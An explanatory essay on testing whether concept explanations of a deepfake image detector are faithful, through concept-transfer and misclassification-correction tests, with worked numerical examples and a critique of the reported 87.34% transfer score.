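# Testing whether concept explanations are faithful by concept transfer and by correcting misclassified images

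## What a concept explanation claims and what the two tests check

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Nobody writes down the rule they end up following. A concept explanation states part of that rule in ordinary terms. It might attribute the label "fake" to an artefact around the mouth, or the label "zebra" to stripes. A concept is a feature that, according to the explanation, the network represents and uses.

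A concept explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the network. Two tests are meant to detect this by editing numbers inside the network and observing its prediction. In concept transfer, the experimenter gives one image the concept values of another and checks whether the prediction changes to match the other image's. In the correction test, the experimenter edits the concepts of a misclassified image and checks whether the prediction becomes correct. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, ran both tests on a deepfake detector, which classifies pictures of faces as real or manipulated.

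Their motivation is practical. Most detectors return only "real" or "fake", which is not enough when somebody has to justify the verdict, as in their example of legal proceedings. They also find existing explanation methods inadequate. Methods that highlight the manipulated region often highlight the whole face. Methods that write a justification in English are easier to follow, but the text often isn't firmly tied to a place in the image and may not match the evidence the detector relied on. If a court hears that a detector flagged a video because of the mouth, the other side can fairly ask whether the mouth affected the verdict, which a picture with the mouth coloured red does not show.

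### Cutting the network in two

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. Any layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part, *g*, turns an image *x* into a representation *h* = *g*(*x*), which is the numbers the network holds at that layer for that image. The upper part, *f*, turns the representation into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The whole network is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, call the two parts the encoder and the head.

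Describing a network as a lower part and an upper part doesn't change the network, but it identifies a point where an experimenter can intervene. The experimenter runs the lower part on an image, alters the resulting representation, and then runs the upper part on the altered version. Both tests work this way and leave the image itself unchanged.

A vision network's representation usually keeps the rough layout of the image. It is a grid with a list of *D* numbers (a "patch embedding") at each position, and each list relates to one patch of the image. In a photo of a face, a concept can therefore be strong at the mouth and absent at the forehead.

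Where to cut the network is a judgement call. Later layers hold more abstract information, but their representations become less varied as the network approaches a single decision. Vanian and colleagues used the 12th residual block of their detector, where a residual block is a group of layers that adds its output to its own input. They still found about 25 independent dimensions there, which together captured over 90% of the variance.

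### Concepts as directions

A list of *D* numbers is a point in a *D*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and moving the point along it adds more of the concept. The idea came into image explanation largely through concept activation vectors. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) obtained these vectors by training a linear classifier to separate, for example, the representations of striped things from those of random pictures. They then used the vectors to measure how sensitive the label "zebra" was to stripes.

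The deepfake study relies on a later method, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs, which assigns two vectors to each concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, introduced it and explain the need for two. The decoding direction *w* is for reading. Take the inner product of *w* with a patch embedding *x*, subtract a threshold *b*, and count the concept as present in that patch if

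*w* · *x* − *b* > 0.

The encoding direction *s*, also called a signal vector, is the vector along which the representation moves when the concept gets stronger. Reading with *w* shows where in the image a concept is, but not whether the upper part of the network responds to it. Testing that requires pushing the representation along *s* and looking at the output. The method finds both vectors without labelled examples of concepts, so people have to name the concepts afterwards.

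Concept explanations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and how far to trust it is unsettled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

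One of the survey's examples shows how much a linear classifier's accuracy can depend on the choice of feature. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal states of a network that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The survey recommends that any claim of linearity name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a similar position, treating the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

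For the deepfake study, the assumption therefore has to hold for the particular features found at one block of one detector. Success with directions in another network is weak support. Tests that edit representations face a further problem. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate two groups of representations well even if no consistent direction turns members of one group into members of the other.

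### The detector and its 16 concepts

The detector is an Xception network, a standard image-classification architecture. It was trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of real face videos and manipulated versions of them. The study groups the fakes by manipulation method: FaceSwap, NeuralTextures, DeepFakes and Face2Face. Vanian and colleagues fitted the direction pairs to the trained detector's representations of the training images, without changing the detector.

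The experimenter has to choose the number of concepts. The authors tried values from 12 to 24 and settled on 16, based on how easy the concepts were to interpret, the accuracy on concept transfer, and the success rate on correction. They therefore used the two tests to help choose the explanation and then to assess it.

Each concept's name is based on how far the concept overlapped with regions of the face such as the nose or the eyes, the five images that activated it most, and a sensitivity score for each class. The sensitivity score describes how the probability of the class changes when the representation is moved along the concept's direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the move has no consistent effect. The names include "fake-mouth", "real-nose" and "fake-eyes".

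With these in hand it is possible to pull apart three claims that a sentence like "the detector flagged this face because of a mouth artefact" runs together:

- The concept is present in the image.
- People can recognise the concept.
- The network uses the concept, so that the answer depends on it.

Four of the 16 concepts show that these are only loosely connected. Each percentage is the share of test images in which the concept crosses its detection threshold.

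| Concept | Name given | Present in real faces | Present in DeepFakes faces | Sensitivity of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | fake-mouth | 13.0% | 81.7% | −0.38 |
| c7 | real-nose-mouth | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| c6 | background | 100.0% | 100.0% | −0.13 |
| c13 | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.98 |

For c3 and c7, presence in the images, recognisability and influence on the verdict agree reasonably well. The background concept, c6, is in every image and anyone can recognise it, but changing it hardly affects the verdict (its score for "fake" is 0.03). Vanian and colleagues list it among four concepts with negligible influence. The other three are named "fake-background", "fake-forehead" and "real-mouth", which suggests that they are evidence for the verdict.

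One unusual concept, c13, has no name, overlaps with no part of the face and appears in no image, yet the score for "real" rises strongly when someone pushes the representation in its direction. A high sensitivity score therefore means that the upper part of the network would respond to such a push. It does not mean that any actual photograph produces one.

A network can also hold information that is easy to read out but has no effect on its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that takes three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k* and *k*. The output weights for these values are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe (a simple classifier or regression fitted to internal values) would recover *i* + *j* from the first value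 without error, but changing that value from 5 to 100 would leave the output at 9 because its weight is 0.

Probing alone therefore cannot establish that a network uses a concept, so careful work now adds an intervention. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to tell individual gorillas apart. A linear probe could read biological traits such as sex and age from the network's representations, scoring up to 0.91 on gorillas it had never seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This showed only that the representations contained the information. The researchers then pushed representations along the direction for sex, and a good share of the network's matches switched to gorillas of the opposite sex, which supports the claim that the network uses this information.

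### Faithfulness and readability

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the prediction. Readability is how easily people can recognise and name a concept. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) measure the two separately in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They measure faithfulness by perturbing the representation and recording the change in output. They measure readability by checking whether the inputs that most strongly activate a concept have something coherent in common.

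Only the claim about use bears on faithfulness. Whether an artefact is in the picture and whether people can recognise it don't depend on what the upper part of the network does with its input. A person might settle the first question by examining the picture closely, without running the detector. Both answers would stay the same if the upper part were replaced with one that processed its input differently.

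*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why it is dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language systems, but its argument also applies to image classifiers. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. The paper also argues that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

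The two properties partly conflict. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, note that a complete copy of the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to a reader. Any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They would rather measure the degree of faithfulness in a way that shows when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A percentage score from an editing test is one possible measure.

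### The two tests in outline

Concept transfer uses two images, a source and a target. The experimenter splits each image's representation into concept coefficients, which are the amounts of each concept measured from a neutral reference point, and a base component, which is what remains when those coefficients are set to neutral. The experimenter then combines the source's base component with the target's concept coefficients. The result is a hybrid representation at the chosen layer, with no corresponding photograph, which the upper part of the network classifies. The transfer succeeds if the network gives the hybrid the same label it gave the target, whether or not that label was correct. Vanian and colleagues report success in 87.34% of cases.

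The correction test takes images that the detector misclassified. The experimenter strengthens some concepts and weakens others to favour the correct label, then runs the upper part of the network again. The study shows the same kind of edit on a face that the detector had called fake. Removing concepts such as "fake-mouth" and "fake-skin" and adding "real-eyes" moved the two class scores step by step until the label flipped. The test score is the share of misclassified images that end up with the right label, which Vanian and colleagues report as 99.8%. This test compares the new output with the image's true label, whereas concept transfer compares it with the network's own earlier answer. They conclude from both results that the concepts they found are the main drivers of the detector's output.

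## How to run and score a concept-transfer test

A concept-transfer test requires a trained classifier, a layer at which to cut it, and a set of concepts with their decoding and encoding directions. The test changes none of these. The experimenter supplies pairs of images and counts successes. The choice of pairs greatly affects what the final percentage means.

### The procedure

Let *h* be an image's representation at the chosen layer, *u* its concept coefficients, and *S* the matrix whose columns are the encoding directions. Splitting the representation means writing it as

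*h* = *base* + *Su*,

where the base component is the neutral point, at which every concept detector sits exactly on its threshold. The test then has six steps.

1. Draw a source image and a target image. Run the unedited network on both and record the two predictions.
2. Split each representation into its base component and its concept coefficients.
3. Keep the source's base component and the target's coefficients, and combine them: *hybrid* = *base*(source) + *Su*(target).
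4. Run the upper part of the network on the hybrid.
5. Count a success if the prediction matches the one the network gave for the target in step 1.
6. Repeat for many pairs and divide the number of successes by the number of pairs.

Pairing an image with itself is a quick way to check the code. The sum in step 3 should then return the original representation, and every transfer should succeed. Mishandling the layer's activation function can make this check fail. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When Doumanoglou and colleagues move a representation to the neutral point while learning the directions, they apply the activation function afterwards, so that the next layer receives the kind of input it normally gets. In the transfer test, applying the function to the base component before adding the coefficients back may produce a result that differs from the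 original. Applying it to the finished hybrid avoids that problem but still changes the representation that the network classifies. Vanian and colleagues don't say whether they did either. Anyone repeating the test has to decide whether and where to apply the function, and should report that decision.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compute the 16 concept coefficients separately for every patch in the image grid, so the coefficients record where each concept appears as well as how strong it is. Vanian and colleagues use the same method, although they write the coefficients as a single vector and don't say explicitly that they are computed per patch. A transfer therefore puts the target's coefficients into the same grid positions of the source, which also transfers the target's spatial layout. If the target has a strong "fake-mouth" concept in the lower middle of the picture, the hybrid will have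 it there too, even if the source's head is turned and that patch shows a cheek.

A transfer's success may therefore depend on where the concepts are as well as on how strong they are. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could shuffle the target's coefficients among the patches and run the transfer again. If the success rate hardly changed, success would depend mostly on the concepts' strength.

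### A worked example

This example uses a representation with one patch and three channels, and an explanation with two concepts. The decoding directions are *w*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *w*₂ = (0, 1, 0), both with threshold 1. The encoding directions are *s*₁ = (1, 0, 0.5) and *s*₂ = (0, 1, −0.5). Each decoding direction has an inner product of 1 with its own encoding direction and 0 with the other, so each coefficient is the reading minus the threshold. The upper part of the network multiplies the three channels by the weights (1, −1, −1) and adds the results to get a score, which means "fake" if positive and "real" if negative.

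The source is (3, 0, 2). Its two readings are 3 and 0, so its coefficients are 2 and −1. Removing that much of each concept leaves the base component:

(3, 0, 2) − 2*s*₁ + 1*s*₂ = (1, 1, 0.5).

The target is (0, 4, 1). The same steps give coefficients of −1 and 3 and a base component of (1, 1, 3). The table shows both images and the two hybrids they can form.

| | Base component | Coefficients | Representation | Score | Prediction |
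|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (3, 0, 2) | 1 | fake |
| Target | (1, 1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 4, 1) | −5 | real |
| Source's base, target's coefficients | (1, 1, 0.5) | (−1, 3) | (0, 4, −1.5) | −2.5 | real |
| Target's base, source's coefficients | (1, 1, 3) | (2, −1) | (3, 0, 4.5) | −1.5 | real |

The third row is the transfer. The network called the source fake and the target real, and it calls the hybrid real, so the transfer succeeds. (A ReLU layer could never output the −1.5 in the third channel. Setting it to zero would change the score to −4 and leave the prediction alone.)

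The last row shows the reverse transfer, in which the two images swap roles. The hybrid now has the coefficients of an image that the network classified as fake, but the network predicts "real" for the hybrid, so this transfer fails.

The transfer fails because the target's base component lowers the score by more than the source's concepts raise it. The source's coefficients (2, −1) contribute 1.5 to the score, and the target's coefficients (−1, 3) contribute −2. The source's base component contributes −0.5, and the target's contributes −3. In both base components the contributions of the first two channels cancel out, so the difference comes entirely from the third channel. Both encoding directions have an entry in that channel, so the concepts account for part of it, but the target has 3 units left over that neither concept covers. These units push the score toward "real".

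A failed transfer therefore means that the network relies on something the concepts miss. If the concepts captured everything relevant, swapping base components would hardly affect the prediction. For this reason, Doumanoglou and colleagues favour directions in training that make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible at the neutral point. In the example, this would give the base components scores near zero. The source's base component is fairly close at −0.5, but the target's is much further away at −3.

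The example also shows that success can depend on the direction of the transfer. With these two images, moving concepts only from the "real" image to the "fake" one would give a success rate of 100%, while moving them only in the opposite direction would give 0%.

A successful transfer also doesn't identify which concept is responsible, because it moves all of them together. Moving only the second coefficient from target to source gives (3, 4, 0), with a score of −1. Moving only the first gives (0, 0, 0.5), with a score of −0.5. Either change alone turns the source from "fake" to "real", but the full transfer doesn't show this. Likewise, the deepfake detector's transfer score measures the effect of 16 concepts together, not the effect of "fake-mouth" alone.

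### What the 87.34% leaves open

Vanian and colleagues conclude from their success rate of 87.34% that copying the coefficients onto a different base "reliably results in the target prediction". That may be right, but the success rate alone isn't enough to show it. They don't say how many pairs they tested, how they drew them, or whether the pairs came from the training or test images. They also give no baseline for comparison.

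A success rate of 87.34% could come from 69 successes in 79 pairs, so the two decimal places don't show that the sample was large. The 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way with 79 independent pairs, and under 1 point with 10,000. Pairs that reuse the same images aren't independent, so the real margin would be wider.

The choice of pairs matters more. If the network classifies both images as fake before any edit, the hybrid counts as a success when it is also classified as fake, which could easily happen even if the concepts were meaningless. Only a differing pair, in which the source and target start with different predictions, requires the transfer to change the prediction.

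Vanian and colleagues don't report the share of differing pairs, but their other results allow an estimate. They list how often each concept occurs in real and fake images, as percentages of the whole test set. Two of the concepts occur in every image, so their percentages must equal the class shares, which are 21.6% real and 78.4% fake. Now assume that the experimenter draws source and target independently at random from this set, and that the network's predictions have the same 21.6/78.4 split as the true labels. The figures that follow are arithmetic under those assumptions, not results from the study. The chance that a pair shares a prediction is

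0.216² + 0.784² = 0.661,

or 66.1%. Only 33.9% of pairs would be differing pairs.

The table breaks this down and adds two procedures that use no concepts. One leaves the source unchanged, and the other always outputs "fake" regardless of the two images.

| Source prediction | Target prediction | Share of pairs | Source left unedited | Always "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | real | 4.7% | succeeds | fails |
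| fake | fake | 61.5% | succeeds | succeeds |
| real | fake | 16.9% | fails | succeeds |
| fake | real | 16.9% | fails | fails |
| **Overall success** | | | **66.1%** | **78.4%** |

So if the pairs were random, 87.34% is only about 9 points higher than the score of a procedure that learns nothing from either image. A reader who assumes that such a procedure would score zero, or even 50%, will overrate the result. Still, nothing suggests that the detector's hybrids all came out fake.

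The same assumptions put limits on how well the transfers worked on differing pairs. Let *r* be the share of pairs with the same prediction, *A* the overall success rate and *E* the success rate on same-prediction pairs. The success rate on differing pairs is then

*D* = (*A* − *rE*) / (1 − *r*).

If every same-prediction pair succeeded, then *E* = 1 and *D* = (0.8734 − 0.6613) / 0.3387, which is 62.6%. If only 80.9% of those pairs succeeded, *D* would be 100%. The published figure is consistent with any *D* in this range. At 100%, every transfer that needed to change the verdict would have done so, whereas at 62.6%, more than a third would have failed.

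The range depends on how the pairs are drawn. If the experimenter had drawn equal numbers of images with each prediction, half of the pairs would be differing pairs and the lower limit would rise to 74.7%. If every pair was a differing pair, the success rate on differing pairs would be 87.34%, a much stronger result. Using training images instead of test images would barely change the range, because the class shares are almost the same (21.8% and 78.2%).

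62.6% should not be treated as the likely value, because same-prediction pairs can fail too. Suppose the worked example had a third image, with the representation (7, 0, 6.5). Its score is 0.5, so the network classifies it as fake, and it has the same base component as the target, (1, 1, 3). Giving it the coefficients of the original source, which is also classified as fake, produces (3, 0, 4.5) again, which the network classifies as real. If 5% of the same-prediction pairs in the deepfake study failed in this way, the success rate on differing pairs would be 72.4%.

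The remedy takes almost no extra work, because step 1 already records both predictions. Experimenters should report pairs with different predictions separately, divided into fake-to-real and real-to-fake transfers, and give the number of pairs in each group. The success rate on same-prediction pairs is still worth reporting, because it shows how often a transfer changes a prediction that should have stayed the same.

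The similarity of the two images in a differing pair also matters. A real face and its own fake, which are easy to pair in FaceForensics++, would have much the same background and pose, and their base components might be similar too. If the base components are identical, the hybrid is identical to the target's representation and the transfer cannot fail. Pairs of unrelated faces are a harder test and provide more information about the concepts.

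### Where the idea of swapping representations comes from

Concept transfer is related to two older methods, one in image explanation and one in causal analysis. Both involve running a network on two inputs and moving part of its internal state for one input into its state for the other.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (*Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, 2019) swapped regions between photographs to explain why a network had chosen one class over another. They took a query image that the network assigned to one class and a "distractor" image that it assigned to another, then replaced cells of the query's feature grid with cells from the distractor's until the prediction changed. In one example, comparing two seabirds, a Crested Auklet and a Red Faced Cormorant, the swap identified the beak as the part that would have to differ.

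Goyal and colleagues' simplest search tries replacing each cell of the query with each cell of the distractor and keeps the replacement that most raises the probability of the distractor's class. It repeats this with the unused cells until the predicted class flips. The aim is to make as few replacements as possible, because replacing every cell would trivially turn the query into the distractor.

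The search by Goyal and colleagues can always succeed eventually, so the informative result is which cells it needed and how few. Concept transfer makes the same edit for every pair, and the informative result is how often that edit works. Goyal and colleagues also move a cell's entire list of numbers, so their method can show that the beak mattered, but not whether its colour or its shape did. Concept coefficients are meant to answer that sort of question. However, all of the pairs Goyal and colleagues use are differing pairs, so the base-rate problem never arises.

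They also let a cell in the distractor replace a cell at a different position in the query, so a beak can replace a beak even if the two birds face different ways. But the search doesn't require the two regions to show the same body part. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) kept the method of replacing cells but selected regions that match in meaning. Concept transfer, as Vanian and colleagues describe it, has no such matching step.

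Concept transfer is related to the interchange intervention, a method from causal abstraction, which is a line of research on whether a network carries out a particular simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes the method using a network that adds three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Somebody might claim that this network first computes *i* + *j* and then adds *k*. The network does contain the value *i* + *j*, but its output doesn't depend on it. To test the claim, we run the network on 2, 3, 4 and again on 10, 20, 30, then copy the value of *i* + *j* from the second run into the first. The proposed algorithm would now return 30 + 4 = 34. The network still returns 9, so the claim is wrong, even though the network and the algorithm both give the right answer on every ordinary input.

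Researchers score these swaps much as they score concept transfers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of matched swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses this measure to assess faithfulness. *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange interventions to train an explainer for multimodal classifiers, which take more than one kind of input. Its training compares the full probability distributions after a swap, not just the winning labels. A concept-transfer test could do the same, because its success rate hides differences between scores that get the same label. In the worked example, the hybrid's score of −2.5 and the target's score of −5 both count as "real".

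Anyone comparing these papers should check the vocabulary first, because the same words name opposite roles.

| Work | Input that receives the swapped part | Input that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanian and colleagues | source | target |
| Goyal and colleagues | query | distractor |
| *Interpretability at Scale* | base | source |
| *CAuSE* | source | base |

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter takes the new internal value from the network's run on another input instead of inventing it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural kind of intervention for neural networks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives the reason that Geiger and colleagues offered, which is that the input and the proposed algorithm then fully determine what the value means. Concept transfer partly shares this restriction.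 Its coefficients come from a real image, but they are combined with another image's base component, and that combination may never have come from any image.

The closest match to concept transfer is a later version of the technique, the distributed interchange intervention described in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It swaps a quantity that is spread over many units of the network, such as a concept direction. In Distributed Alignment Search, researchers use these swaps to find the directions, so a high success rate on the same swaps is partly a result of training for it. The direction pairs in the deepfake study came from a different objective, so their transfer score is somewhat more independent evidence, although Vanian and colleagues consulted that score when they chose to use 16 concepts.

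Causal abstraction also requires more detailed predictions, because its hypotheses specify what the network should output after each individual swap. In a concept transfer, all the coefficients move and the only prediction is that the label will match the target's. The stricter approach would suit the deepfake detector well. An experimenter would state beforehand what should happen when only "fake-mouth" moves from a manipulated face to a real one, and then count how often it does.

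## When a concept transfer succeeds without faithful concepts

A transfer uses less of an explanation than it seems to. Suppose, as in the worked example, that each decoding direction has an inner product of 1 with its own encoding direction and 0 with the others. The coefficients are then *u* = *W*ᵀ*h* − *b*, where the columns of *W* are the decoding directions and *b* lists the thresholds. If *h*ₛ and *h*ₜ are the representations of the source and the target, the hybrid works out as

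*hybrid* = *h*ₛ + *SW*ᵀ(*h*ₜ − *h*ₛ).

The transfer takes the difference between the two images, passes it through the matrix *SW*ᵀ and adds the result to the source. The thresholds cancel out. Changing them would change which concepts count as present in an image, but every hybrid would stay the same, and so would the score. (This no longer holds if the experimenter applies a ReLU to the base component before adding the coefficients back.)

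Learned directions satisfy the assumption only approximately, so Doumanoglou and colleagues correct the coefficients with a pseudo-inverse (a generalised matrix inverse) of *W*ᵀ*S*. The arguments below still hold with that correction. The arguments about mixing, size and training are derived from the formula, not from the deepfake study's results.

### Mixed concepts get the same score

Suppose we replace *S* by *SR*, *W*ᵀ by *R*⁻¹*W*ᵀ and *b* by *R*⁻¹*b*, where *R* is any invertible 16 × 16 matrix. Each new encoding direction is a blend of the old ones, and the new decoding directions measure the blended amounts. But *SR* times *R*⁻¹*W*ᵀ is still *SW*ᵀ, so the hybrids don't change. On the same pairs, the explanation with blended concepts would also score exactly 87.34%.

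Two concepts are enough to show this. In the worked example, let the new encoding directions be the sum and the difference of the old ones, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1). The matching decoding directions are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0), with thresholds 1 and 0. The target's coefficients change from (−1, 3) to (1, −2), but the hybrid is still (0, 4, −1.5) and its score is still −2.5. The source's score before any edit is 1, which means "fake". The two explanations give different results only when we change the coefficients one at a time.

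| Moved from target to source | Score with original concepts | Score with blended concepts |
|---|---|---|
| First coefficient only | −0.5 (real) | 1 (fake) |
| Second coefficient only | −1 (real) | −2.5 (real) |
| Both | −2.5 (real) | −2.5 (real) |

Either original concept is enough to change the classification, whereas the first blended concept has no effect and the second produces the entire change. A full transfer can't distinguish these accounts because it tests the subspace that the directions span together, not the individual concepts.

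Training also doesn't show whether the network uses "fake-mouth" or one of its possible blends. Only one term in Doumanoglou and colleagues' training objective involves the upper part of the network. This is the uncertainty loss, which is lowest when the network's prediction at the neutral point is as uncertain as possible. It depends only on the base component, which blending leaves unchanged. "Fake-mouth" is therefore selected over its blends by the rest of the method, such as a preference for patches to which few detectors respond. Such criteria may be a good reason to prefer one set of concepts, but they aren't evidence about how the network uses them.

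The remedy is to transfer single concepts or small groups and to write down the expected effect beforehand. Some predictions can already be based on the published concept frequencies: in the test set of Vanian and colleagues, "fake-nose" occurs in 91.4% of DeepFakes faces but only 3.1% of NeuralTextures faces. Moving it alone from a DeepFakes face to a real one should therefore push the verdict toward "fake", while moving it from a NeuralTextures face should usually have little effect.

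NeuralTextures fakes would be a hard case for the whole explanation, because by these frequencies they look almost like real faces.

| Concept | Present in real faces | Present in NeuralTextures faces |
|---|---|---|
| fake-mouth | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| fake-skin | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| fake-nose | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| fake-eyes | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| fake-nose-mouth | 23.6% | 24.0% |

If the detector still classifies most of these images as fake, it must be using evidence that the frequencies don't capture. That evidence could be in the strength of the concepts or in the base component. Transfers between NeuralTextures fakes and real faces would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

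Some successful transfers could also depend on the unnamed concept c13, which the explanation describes as absent from every image. This concept never crosses its threshold, but its coefficient is its reading minus that threshold, so the coefficient can still vary below zero. A full transfer changes this coefficient along with the other 15, and the "real" score is very sensitive to the c13 direction. Repeating the test with c13 held at the source's value would show how many successes depend on it.

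Moving one concept at a time assumes that concepts occupy separate parts of the representation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy rests on a similar assumption, which real networks may violate. Four of the detector's concepts have "mouth" in their names, so it makes sense to move those four together as well as separately.

### Enough directions copy the whole target

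Suppose that an explanation has as many independent directions as the layer has channels. Then *SW*ᵀ is the identity matrix, and the formula for the hybrid reduces to *h*ₜ. The base component becomes *Sb*, which is the same for every image. The transfer replaces the source entirely with the target, so it scores 100% even if the directions are random and have no meaning.

The deepfake explanation has 16 directions, far fewer than the layer has channels, but Vanian and colleagues found that about 25 dimensions capture over 90% of the variance at this layer. If an experimenter picks 16 perpendicular directions at random inside a 25-dimensional space and uses each for both reading and writing, those directions carry on average 16/25, or 64%, of the variation in that space.

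That can be enough to change a label. If the upper part of the network were linear, and the source had a score of 3 and the target a score of −3, random directions of this kind would move the score 64% of the way on average, from 3 to −0.84. The hybrid would get the target's label, and the transfer would count as a success. With a less extreme target, at −1, the hybrid would end up at 0.44 and the transfer would fail. Individual draws would scatter around these averages, so these figures don't estimate the success rate of random directions on the real detector, but they do show that it could be well above zero.

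Interpreting a transfer score therefore requires running the same test on an equal number of random or purely statistical control directions, and the choice of control matters a great deal.

| Where the 16 control directions come from | Variation they carry |
|---|---|
| At random from all channels, in a layer with 1,000 channels | 1.6% of the total, on average |
| At random from the 25 main dimensions | 64% of the variation in those dimensions, on average |
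| The first 16 principal components | At least 64% of the variation in those dimensions |
| Random blends of the 16 learned directions | Exactly as much as the learned directions |

Useful controls for the learned directions are random directions from the 25 main dimensions, over many draws, and principal components, which are the directions along which the representations vary most. Beating random directions from the full channel space would prove very little, because they miss nearly everything that distinguishes one image from another. Random blends of the learned directions are useless as a control because they must score the same as the learned directions.

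Principal components may be hard to beat at concept transfer. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared them with directions from their own method on a network that recognises places, using 384 directions of each kind. The network's outputs were more sensitive to the principal components, with an average sensitivity of 0.73 against 0.58 and 0.61 for two versions of their method. But the principal components were much worse concept detectors, with a precision of 0.26 against 0.82 and 0.81. Directions can therefore influence a network strongly without corresponding to anything recognisable. Sensitivity is a different measure from transfer success, so this result doesn't predict how principal components would score on the deepfake detector, but it is a reason to test them there.

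### Training can make agreement almost automatic

The uncertainty loss favors directions whose base components give uncertain predictions. If the upper part of the network is linear, this nearly guarantees a high transfer score. The network's score for any representation is then the score for its base component plus a contribution from its coefficients. The hybrid and the target have the same coefficients, so their scores differ only by the difference between their base components' scores.

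If training has brought every base score to within 0.1 of zero, the hybrid's score is within 0.2 of the target's, so the labels must agree whenever the target's score is further than 0.2 from zero. In the worked example, the base scores were −0.5 and −3, and the gap of 2.5 between them made the reverse transfer fail.

An explanation can satisfy this condition with just one direction. In the worked example, the upper part multiplies the channels by (1, −1, −1) and adds the results. An explanation could use those weights as its only decoding direction, with a threshold of zero and (1, 0, 0) as the encoding direction. Its coefficient would then be the network's score, which is 1 for the source and −5 for the target. Giving the source the target's coefficient produces (−3, 0, 2), which scores −5, the same as the target. Transfer would succeed between any two images.

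This "concept" is just the network's answer, so an explanation based on it would amount to saying that the face looked fake because its fakeness was high. Adding 15 more directions wouldn't reveal the problem, because transfer is perfect as long as some combination of the decoding directions reproduces the score, whatever the other directions are. A detector with two labels is especially vulnerable to this problem, because if its upper part is linear, one direction is enough to decide between the labels.

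The deepfake detector is nonlinear above the cut: in the standard Xception design, two more convolutional layers with ReLUs follow the 12th block before the network averages over positions and computes its class scores. The uncertainty loss still controls the output at the neutral point, but not how restoring the coefficients changes that output.

A small nonlinear example shows how a transfer can fail even though training has fully minimised the loss. Let *u* be a concept coefficient, let *v* be a channel in the base component, and let the upper part compute |*u* + *v*| − |*u* − *v*|, which is possible with a single layer of ReLUs. When *u* = 0, the score is 0 for every *v*, so the base components are neutral. When *u* = 1, the score is 2 if *v* = 1 and −2 if *v* = −1, so a transfer between images with these two values of *v* would fail.

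So training alone doesn't explain the 87.34%, but the published figure doesn't show how much training contributed. An experimenter could measure this by adding the target's coefficients once to the source's base component and once to the target's own, then comparing the two changes in score. If the two changes are nearly equal for most pairs, the upper part behaves additively in this region, and the transfer test mostly confirms that the loss was low. A stricter control would learn 16 directions using the uncertainty loss alone, with nothing in training to encourage recognisable concepts. If those directions transferred just as well, the transfer score would not be evidence that the concepts' names are accurate.

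### Choosing the explanation by its score

Vanian and colleagues used the two test scores to help them settle on 16 concepts. The score of an option chosen this way tends to be too high, because the option may have scored well by luck.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose they had tried all 13 whole numbers from 12 to 24, each with the same true success rate of about 87%, and kept the highest score. With independent errors and 1,000 independent pairs per setting, that score would exceed the true rate by about 1.8 percentage points on average. With 100 pairs, it would exceed it by about 5.5 points. These figures are pessimistic because scores on overlapping images would rise and fall together and readability also influenced the choice. Luck is unlikely to explain much of the result if the sample was large.

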